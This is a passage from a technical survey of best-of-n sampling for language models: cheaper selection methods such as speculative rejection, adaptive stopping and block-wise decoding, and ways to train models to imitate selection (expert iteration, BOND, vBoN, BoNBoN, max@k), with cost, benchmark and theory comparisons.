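With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a score for which best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs, at a similar waiting time. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, because its shorter replies left fewer chances to reject. GPT-4 Turbo also compared replies from both methods with those of best-of-120. After correction for length, speculative rejection won 70% of the time on average across three language models and best-of-3,840 won 63%, although best-of-3,840 did better for one of the three, Mistral 7B.

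The comparison used a standard function from a popular software library to run best-of-n, so the savings may be smaller against a well-optimised server. The method can also discard a reply that starts badly and ends well, because developers train most reward models on complete texts.

### Setting n by difficulty

Some prompts yield a good reply in two or three samples, and others need dozens. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the decision to draw another candidate as a version of Pandora's box, an economics problem about paying to open boxes with unknown prizes. If each candidate costs c, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold τ, at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost:

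$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; r - \tau)\big] = c$$

If we measure scores as quantiles, the left side is $(1-\tau)^2/2$. When $c = 0.005$, the threshold is the 90th percentile, and reaching it takes ten draws on average.

In theory, stopping at a score threshold can save nearly half the samples. Best-of-40 has an average quantile of 40/41, and a threshold reaches the same quantile with an average of 20.5 draws. But a real system doesn't know how the scores for a new prompt are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper part of the distribution from the scores so far, and set the threshold a little high to allow for errors. With four language models and two reward models, their method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n for the same quality. The savings were largest for the strictest quality targets. In the break-even example, a saving of 30% would raise the break-even point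 from 39,000 requests to about 56,000.

The drawback is that their method generates candidates one after another. If ten candidates take ten times as long as one, few users would accept the delay. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow only two batches. If the best reply in the first batch is at quantile u, a second batch of m candidates raises the best quantile by an average of

$$\frac{m}{m+1} - u + \frac{u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

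With 16 more candidates, the expected gain is 0.051 if the first batch reached the 90th percentile, but only 0.003 if it reached the 98th. The program draws the second batch only if this gain is worth the compute and the wait. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is slow.

In simulations, this saved 10% of the samples needed to match best-of-40. With the exact distribution of scores, it would have saved 25%. When Jacobson and colleagues counted waiting time too, the saving ranged from about zero to 28%. It was largest when delays counted heavily and larger batches took proportionally longer. They used real reward scores but simulated the delays, so the results on a live server could differ.

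When a system has several prompts to answer at once, it can move samples from easy prompts to hard ones. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *AdaBoN*, give an example of two prompts with hit rates of 95% and 5%. Splitting 50 samples evenly solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing ten for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises this to 1.87. Their method applies the same idea to reward scores, giving each remaining sample to the prompt where it should add most. Across 12 pairs of language and reward models, it was competitive with an even split of 20% more samples. Jacobson and colleagues note that it has no advantage for a single prompt, because it uses the same number of samples as best-of-n and takes twice as long.

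Savings can also be very small. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested small models on mathematics. In four results, the adaptive method averaged 6.9 to 7.9 samples, a saving of 1% to 14% compared with always drawing eight. In the same tests, best-of-3 and best-of-5 often did worse than a single sample, so the quality of the selector mattered more than the number of samples saved.

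### Choosing block by block

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, reduce the number of candidates by choosing more often. Their program draws K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the best one, and draws K more from there. To compare unfinished texts, they train a prefix scorer, which predicts the final reward if the starting model writes the rest:

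$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

Choosing by blocks takes about as much compute as best-of-n with the same number of candidates. When the goal was longer replies, six candidates per block matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence while generating about an eighth as much text. When the goal was helpful and harmless dialogue or good summaries, choosing by blocks improved substantially on the starting model but didn't match best-of-n, probably because helpfulness is harder than length to predict from an unfinished text. The prefix scorer matched human preferences on 63% of pairs of complete dialogue replies, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model.

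Rashid and colleagues object to predicting the average outcome, and instead train a scorer to predict the best possible continuation. Suppose one opening leads to replies with scores of 6 and −6 equally often, and another always leads to a score of 4. The prefix scorer, which predicts the average, prefers the second opening, although the best reply starts with the first. Which prediction is better depends on how many continuations are left to choose from. With six, the first opening would lead to a score of 6 about 98% of the time, but with one, it would do so only half the time.

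The scorer FaRMA steers every token. Earlier methods of this kind ran the scorer separately for each likely next token, about 600 times for a 60-token summary, while FaRMA rates all possible next tokens in one run at each step. The table compares methods on 100 summaries. One method, CARDS, redraws passages until they score high enough.

| Method | Average reward | Time to write 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
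| Starting model | 0.98 | 2 minutes |
| ARGS (earlier token-level method) | 1.46 | 32 minutes |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 minutes |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 minutes |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 minutes |

If all the GPUs were comparable, PPO's faster generation would make up for its 106 minutes of training after about 700 summaries compared with CARDS, and after about 3,500 compared with FaRMA. But FaRMA's scorer also took 70 minutes to train on four slower GPUs, so FaRMA saved little or no training compute over PPO. The paper didn't time best-of-n.

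Training and selection can also be combined. Mudgal and colleagues applied block-by-block selection to a model already trained with DPO. With eight candidates per block, the trained model had about the same win rate and KL divergence as the starting model had with 32. If training and generation used as much compute as in the earlier example, saving 24 candidates per request would offset the training compute after 25,000 requests.

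### When something other than cost decides

A developer who can't change a model's weights must use selection or another method that leaves them unchanged. Some companies fine-tune their closed models for customers, but they don't always let the customer choose the reward.

Selection also suits rules that change often. If a company revises its style guide every week, a new classifier can enforce it the same day, while a trained model would have to answer enough requests to break even within the week. Once the rules settle, the developer can still train a model to imitate the selected outputs. Selection also makes it easier to replace the language model. Mudgal and colleagues used their prefix scorer with two other models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-n on both.

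Selection is also useful when a developer has several objectives, because the developer can adjust the balance between them for each request, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fixes one balance per training run. In one experiment, optimising for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. Subtracting points for length during generation prevented this, although the win rate fell somewhat.

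For rare but important requests, the compute used per request hardly matters. With the figures from the example, using best-of-64 on 200 legal letters a year would take about 2% of the compute used by the training run.

Training has the advantage when a reply must start immediately. A voice assistant can't wait for 16 complete answers before it speaks. Choosing the best candidate for each block of text, instead of for the whole answer, shortens the delay and makes streaming possible, but the system still has to wait for each block's slowest candidate and for the scorer.

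Training also makes more sense at very high volume. At 100 million requests a day, best-of-16 would add as much computation each day as about 2,600 training runs of the example's size. A provider might still use selection for difficult requests or for customers who pay more.

### Parallel attempts in current systems

Selection suits coding agents because a program can run tests on each attempt. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes an open-source agent that makes several attempts at a software problem and uses a trained scorer to pick one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects, the agent solved 60.6% with one attempt and 66.4% with five. It took 2,000 more attempts to solve 29 more problems, or about 69 for each.

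The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a system that writes ten candidate changes for each problem, along with tests for them. It runs the tests and keeps the three changes that pass the most. Another agent then chooses among these, so the expensive final comparison covers only three candidates.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified normally and 82.0% with parallel compute, according to Anthropic figures listed in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a page by Verdent, which sells a coding agent.

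OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The second figure is a pass@4 score, which counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. A product that generates four attempts and returns one would match it only if its scorer picked a correct attempt whenever there was one.

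Agents can also run in parallel to divide up a task. OpenAI's release text for GPT-5.6, which Tabbit reposted, describes an "ultra" setting that coordinates several agents to finish complex work faster. If each agent does a different part, the extra compute speeds up the work but doesn't produce several complete attempts to choose from.

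## Can a model be trained to write what selection would have chosen?

Best-of-n can also produce training data. The developer runs it once on many prompts, trains the model on the selected outputs, and then generates only one sample per request. In experiments so far, the trained models have kept part of the benefit, but best-of-n has usually performed better.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method, which many developers call rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the outputs that best-of-n selects, as if an expert had written them. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Dubois and colleagues call this expert iteration. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples from 2023, the RAFT method (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and Meta's chat model Llama 2. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow,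 Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) adds STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, and ReST-EM, a version of the ReST method.

Fine-tuning on winners is closely related to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n makes a text at quantile u about $n u^{n-1}$ times as common, so the average update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,n\,u^{n-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

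The first step of training on best-of-$n$ winners is a policy gradient step with $n u^{n-1}$ in place of the advantage, where $u$ is the fraction of the model's samples that score lower than the text. These weights average 1, and subtracting 1 from all of them would not change the average update. Training on the winners of best-of-4 therefore has the same average effect as giving a negative advantage to every text below the 63rd percentile, even though the model is never trained on a losing text.

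Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples from the model as it changes, whereas training on best-of-n winners uses a fixed set of samples until the next round. A model trained on the winners that could represent any distribution would reach the best-of-n distribution and then stop changing.

Among the four replies to the dinner invitation, C wins the first batch. One training step of size 0.4 on C alone raises its probability from 25% to 33.2% and lowers each of the others to 22.3%. The reinforcement learning step also used the losers' scores, so it lowered the curt "No" to 21.3% but left "I can't come that day" at 24.5%. The winner alone doesn't show which loser was nearly good enough. Over many batches the second-best reply also wins sometimes, and the model settles at 68.4% for C. A second round of best-of-4 would raise that to 99.0%.

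AlpacaFarm shows that a model trained to imitate selection can lose much of the gain from selection. In the human comparisons, expert iteration won 45.7% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the starting model and 50.7% for best-of-1024. It therefore kept about a fifth of the gain, and with standard errors of nearly two points it may have kept none. Expert iteration kept more of the gain, about 60%, when simulated annotators supplied both the training data and the evaluation. It then won 41.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the starting model and 45.0% for best-of-1024.

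Two related methods did worse. One fine-tuned the model on whichever of two replies the crowdworkers had preferred, which is best-of-2 with a human scorer. Its human win rate was 37.9%, below the starting model's. The other, Quark, sorts samples into bins by reward and trains on the top bin, with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Its samples' rewards rose during training, but it won only 35.6% of simulated comparisons. Dubois and colleagues conclude that training the benefit of best-of-n into a model isn't straightforward, and that this may be why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful.

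### Two directions of divergence

Newer methods treat best-of-n as a target distribution and use KL divergence to measure how far the model is from it. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it can be measured in two directions. Forward KL averages over the texts that best-of-n returns and is large if the model would seldom write some of them. Backward KL averages over the texts that the model writes and is large if best-of-n would seldom return some of them.

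The table compares two very simple models with best-of-4 on the dinner invitation. The values are in nats.

| Model | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 25% for each reply | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| Always writes C | infinite | 0.38 |

The untrained model is the better imitation under forward KL, because it at least covers every reply that best-of-4 might return. Under backward KL, the model that always writes C is better, because best-of-4 often returns C.

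Fine-tuning on winners minimises forward KL. A model that can't match their distribution exactly tends to spread its probability too widely, including on mediocre texts. Minimising backward KL tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few good texts, and may lose variety.

### BOND

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, is a method from Google DeepMind that combines the two. If $\pi^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n distribution and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

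$$(1-w)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big)$$

This loss is a weighted form of the Jeffreys divergence. Minimizing its first term amounts to fine-tuning on the best-of-n winners. The gradient of the second term is a policy gradient with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is the exact optimum of this KL-penalized reward.

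With a logarithmic reward, moving a text from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving one from the 50th to the 100th. Training therefore does more to avoid bad texts than to find excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking. There is some reason to agree, since the reward can never exceed zero. A text that the scorer overrates by 10,000 points gets no more reward than any other text at the top of the ranking, although the ranking itself can still be wrong.

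To estimate u, the program draws 16 texts from the starting model for the same prompt and counts the share that score no higher than the text in question. Sessa and colleagues tried three values of w on a summarisation task with n = 8. With w at 0.5, the model came close to the best-of-8 distribution on both forward and backward KL, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. Setting w to 0.5 also raised the quantiles of the model's summaries about as much as backward KL alone did. Forward KL alone raised them less, which may partly explain expert iteration's weak result in AlpacaFarm.

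Training with a large n is difficult because finding each winner takes n samples, and small errors in a text's estimated percentile u become large errors in its weight $u^{n-1}$. With 64 candidates, mistaking the 99th percentile for the 95th makes the weight 13 times too small. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating selection with a small n. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is distributed like the best of four original draws, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024. In their tests, repeated rounds with n = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward, while the reward from single-round training with n up to 16 levelled off.

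J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, needs only three samples per prompt, one from the model and two from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the model's past weights. The model is trained to imitate the better anchor sample. Its own sample gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor samples, and zero otherwise. This reward is a crude substitute for log u. A median text scores below both anchor samples one time in four, so its average reward is −log 16 divided by 4, which is exactly log 0.5, the value of log u for a median text.

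Sessa and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which they ran at four strengths of the KL penalty. J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs. They didn't test PPO, and they measured reward by the proxy score. Developers don't have to choose a penalty in advance with J-BOND, but they do have to decide when to stop, because the model keeps moving away from its starting point for as long as training runs. Each round of best-of-2 can double a text's probability, so J-BOND lacks the fixed limit on that increase that protects users of ordinary best-of-n.

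### vBoN

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use backward KL alone. Their method, vBoN, can be trained by maximising

$$(n-1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F(y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where F(y) is the share of the starting model's texts that score lower than y. They prove that this is a lower bound on their full objective, the negative of the backward KL, and models trained on either one performed similarly.

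In this formula n only sets the strength of steering, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no additional samples. Amini and colleagues use samples to estimate F for every prompt before training begins. On 5,000 film-review prompts, a statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 samples and from 600. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results.

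They optimise the objective with PPO, so a comparison with ordinary PPO mostly tests the effect of changing the reward. In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model had to write positive continuations of film reviews. The researchers trained each method at several strengths and identified the runs on the frontier, where no other run had both a better result and a lower KL divergence. The table gives each method's share of the frontier.

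| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on raw rewards | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Ordinary best-of-n did better than all of these. Fine-tuning on its winners did not give a good balance of reward and drift.

The second experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with n set to 100 and a larger reward model as the judge. vBoN clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about level at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-n was ahead of both at every temperature. The trained models did about as well on posts about new subjects as on the relationship posts they were trained on. Neither experiment used human judgments.

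### BoNBoN

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose in the same paper as their win-rate result, doesn't estimate quantiles at all. For each prompt it keeps the best and the worst of n candidates. Best-of-n multiplies a text's frequency by $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of log u is −1/n for the best candidate and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. In a model that has learned the best-of-n distribution, the log-ratio to the starting model should therefore be higher for the best text than for the worst, on average by

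$$g_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For eight candidates this is 18.2 nats. With $y_b$ for the best text and $y_w$ for the worst, the loss has the form

$$-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - g_n\right]^2$$

The first term is the forward KL of ordinary imitation. The second resembles DPO's loss but sets a definite target for the gap, so training doesn't push the two texts further apart once the gap reaches that target. The constant α balances the terms.

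Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with eight candidates on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the change in reply length as a sign of unintended side effects. When length changed only slightly, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than the other training methods they tried.

Amini and colleagues got much poorer results from BoNBoN. On the Reddit summaries, it was competitive only at low temperatures, and at high ones its average reward fell close to the starting model's or below it. The tasks and settings differed, and each team reports the best results for its own method. An independent comparison with human judges would be more informative than either team's results.

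### Training a model to be sampled many times

All these methods train the model for the case where the user gets a single sample. A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n can instead train for the best result among n samples, with an objective such as max@k. If the model will get 32 attempts at a problem, raising its success rate from 50% to 90% per attempt helps little, so training should focus on problems it rarely solves.

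With a pass-or-fail check, the slope of the success rate shows how much a small rise in the hit rate p is worth:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^n\big] = n(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For 32 attempts, the slope is 23 at a hit rate of 1%, 1.2 at 10% and 0.03 at 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the hit rate itself, so its slope is always 1.

Chow and colleagues developed several training methods on this principle and also handled the case where an imperfect learned verifier picks the winner. Picking the winner has no useful gradient, so they replaced the best-of-n distribution with the nearly identical one from Gui and colleagues, which reweights texts by $e^{cu}$.

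The main experiments used Gemma 2B on the MATH benchmark. Before training, the model had a correct answer among 32 samples for 60.0% of problems, but the verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%. Training with the verifier in the loop raised the verifier's success rate to 30.8% but hardly changed how often the samples included a correct answer, which suggests that the model learned to write answers the verifier could judge well. Training with the true answers instead raised the share of problems with a correct sample to 67.0%, but helped less when the verifier had to choose. This is a reason for developers to train with the same scorer they will use afterwards.

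On programming problems, standard reinforcement learning lowered the success rate with 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%, while the best of the new methods raised it to 67.1%.

In the verifier experiment, single-sample accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. Chow and colleagues suspect that considering 32 candidates at a time during training led the model to better answers overall.

In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) found a clearer trade-off. They multiply the usual training signal by a weight that depends on how the developer will use the samples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on correct answers to MATH problems, giving less weight to problems the model could already solve within the planned number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

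| Trained for | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt (ordinary fine-tuning) | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| 4 attempts | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| 16 attempts | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| 64 attempts | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

In each column, the best model is the one trained for that number of attempts. Training for 64 attempts gained 7.8 points at 64 and lost 2.3 points at one. The standard errors are about two points, so the gain is much more certain than the loss.

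For best-of-n with scores on a scale, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each text's advantage by $n u^{n-1}$, the same factor that appears when a model is trained on winners. Here u is the text's percentile written as a fraction, which they estimate from its rank within its group of samples. With n = 8, a text at the 95th percentile gets a weight of 5.6 and a median text gets 0.06, so nearly all the learning comes from the top few attempts. But the updates become noisier as n grows, because they depend on fewer texts.

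They tested this last version only on models that generate proteins. In one task, the reward had a modest peak that was easy to reach and a higher one beyond a region of bad scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the modest peak, with an average reward of 3.18 for single samples, while training for best-of-8 reached 9.82. In a second task, training for best-of-8 lowered the average for single samples from 7.26 to 5.67 but raised the best of 32 from 8.89 to 9.94. Training for best-of-8 thus seems to make single samples worse only when ordinary training would have found the best region by itself. The effect on the tone or style of text remains untested.

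### A theory of when imitation beats selection

Suppose a developer can either fine-tune a model on good answers or train a scorer and use best-of-n. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare the two in a simplified world where every prompt and answer is a string of bits. A fixed rule determines each correct next bit, and an answer has T bits. The learner has a set of possible next-bit predictors, and d measures how flexible that set is. (It is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way.)

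For fine-tuning, the learner gets m correct answers and picks the predictor that makes the fewest next-bit errors. For best-of-n, the learner gets m answers from the starting model, each labeled right or wrong, and fits a scorer to the labels. The starting model must answer every prompt correctly with probability at least α.

If the true rule is in the learner's set and only the final bit counts, the error rates are at most about

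$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{d \log T}{m}, \qquad \text{best-of-}n\text{: } \frac{d\,T \log m}{-\log(1-\alpha)\; m}$$

Lengthening the answer from 100 bits to 1,000 multiplies the bound for fine-tuning by 1.5 and the bound for best-of-n by 10. Fine-tuning does better because each correct answer shows every step, while the scorer must learn all T steps from a single mark. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot avoid the factor of T in the worst case. If the mark depends on the whole answer being right, the factor falls to log T and the difference between the methods mostly disappears.

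A low hit rate also hurts best-of-n. The theorem uses $\log m / (-\log(1-\alpha))$ candidates. With $m = 10{,}000$ training examples, that is about 13 candidates at a hit rate $\alpha$ of 50% and 87 at 10%.

The comparison changes if no predictor in the set matches the true rule. Fine-tuning trains the model to continue a correct opening, but in use the model has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can put it in a situation it never trained on. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with two predictors, one that always gets the final bit right and one that always gets it wrong. Fine-tuning picks the second, however much data there is. Best-of-n can't fail so completely if its scorer is reasonably accurate. With a hit rate of 50%, plenty of data and a scorer that errs on 1% of the starting model's answers, their bound guarantees that best-of-n is correct at least 92% of the time.

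In a third case, the true rule is in the set but the training answers vary, as they do when people reach the same result in different ways. Both methods eventually succeed. If the set of predictors is finite, the amount of data best-of-n needs doesn't grow with the length of the answer, while fine-tuning in the worst case needs an amount proportional to that length.

The winners of best-of-n usually vary in this way, since a language model can write many good answers to one prompt. This may help explain why plain imitation of winners has done poorly, though the theorem concerns worst cases and tiny, deterministic predictors. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning uses an expert's answers, whereas a developer who trains on winners can only use answers the starting model could write.

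Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model is flexible enough to learn the task exactly, and best-of-n when it isn't. If they are right, fine-tuning should improve relative to best-of-n as models grow more capable, especially for long answers. They started from a 2021 OpenAI experiment on school mathematics, in which best-of-n with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. They infer that even the 175-billion-parameter model may not have been able to fit those problems perfectly.

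### Use in released models

In 2024, Google used J-BOND to train the open models Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the larger Gemma 1.1 model beat Mistral 7B Instruct on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit J-BOND alone.

Somerstep and colleagues call best-of-n a crucial ingredient of the DeepSeek models, citing the 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The development of this family of models thus involved both selection and reinforcement learning.
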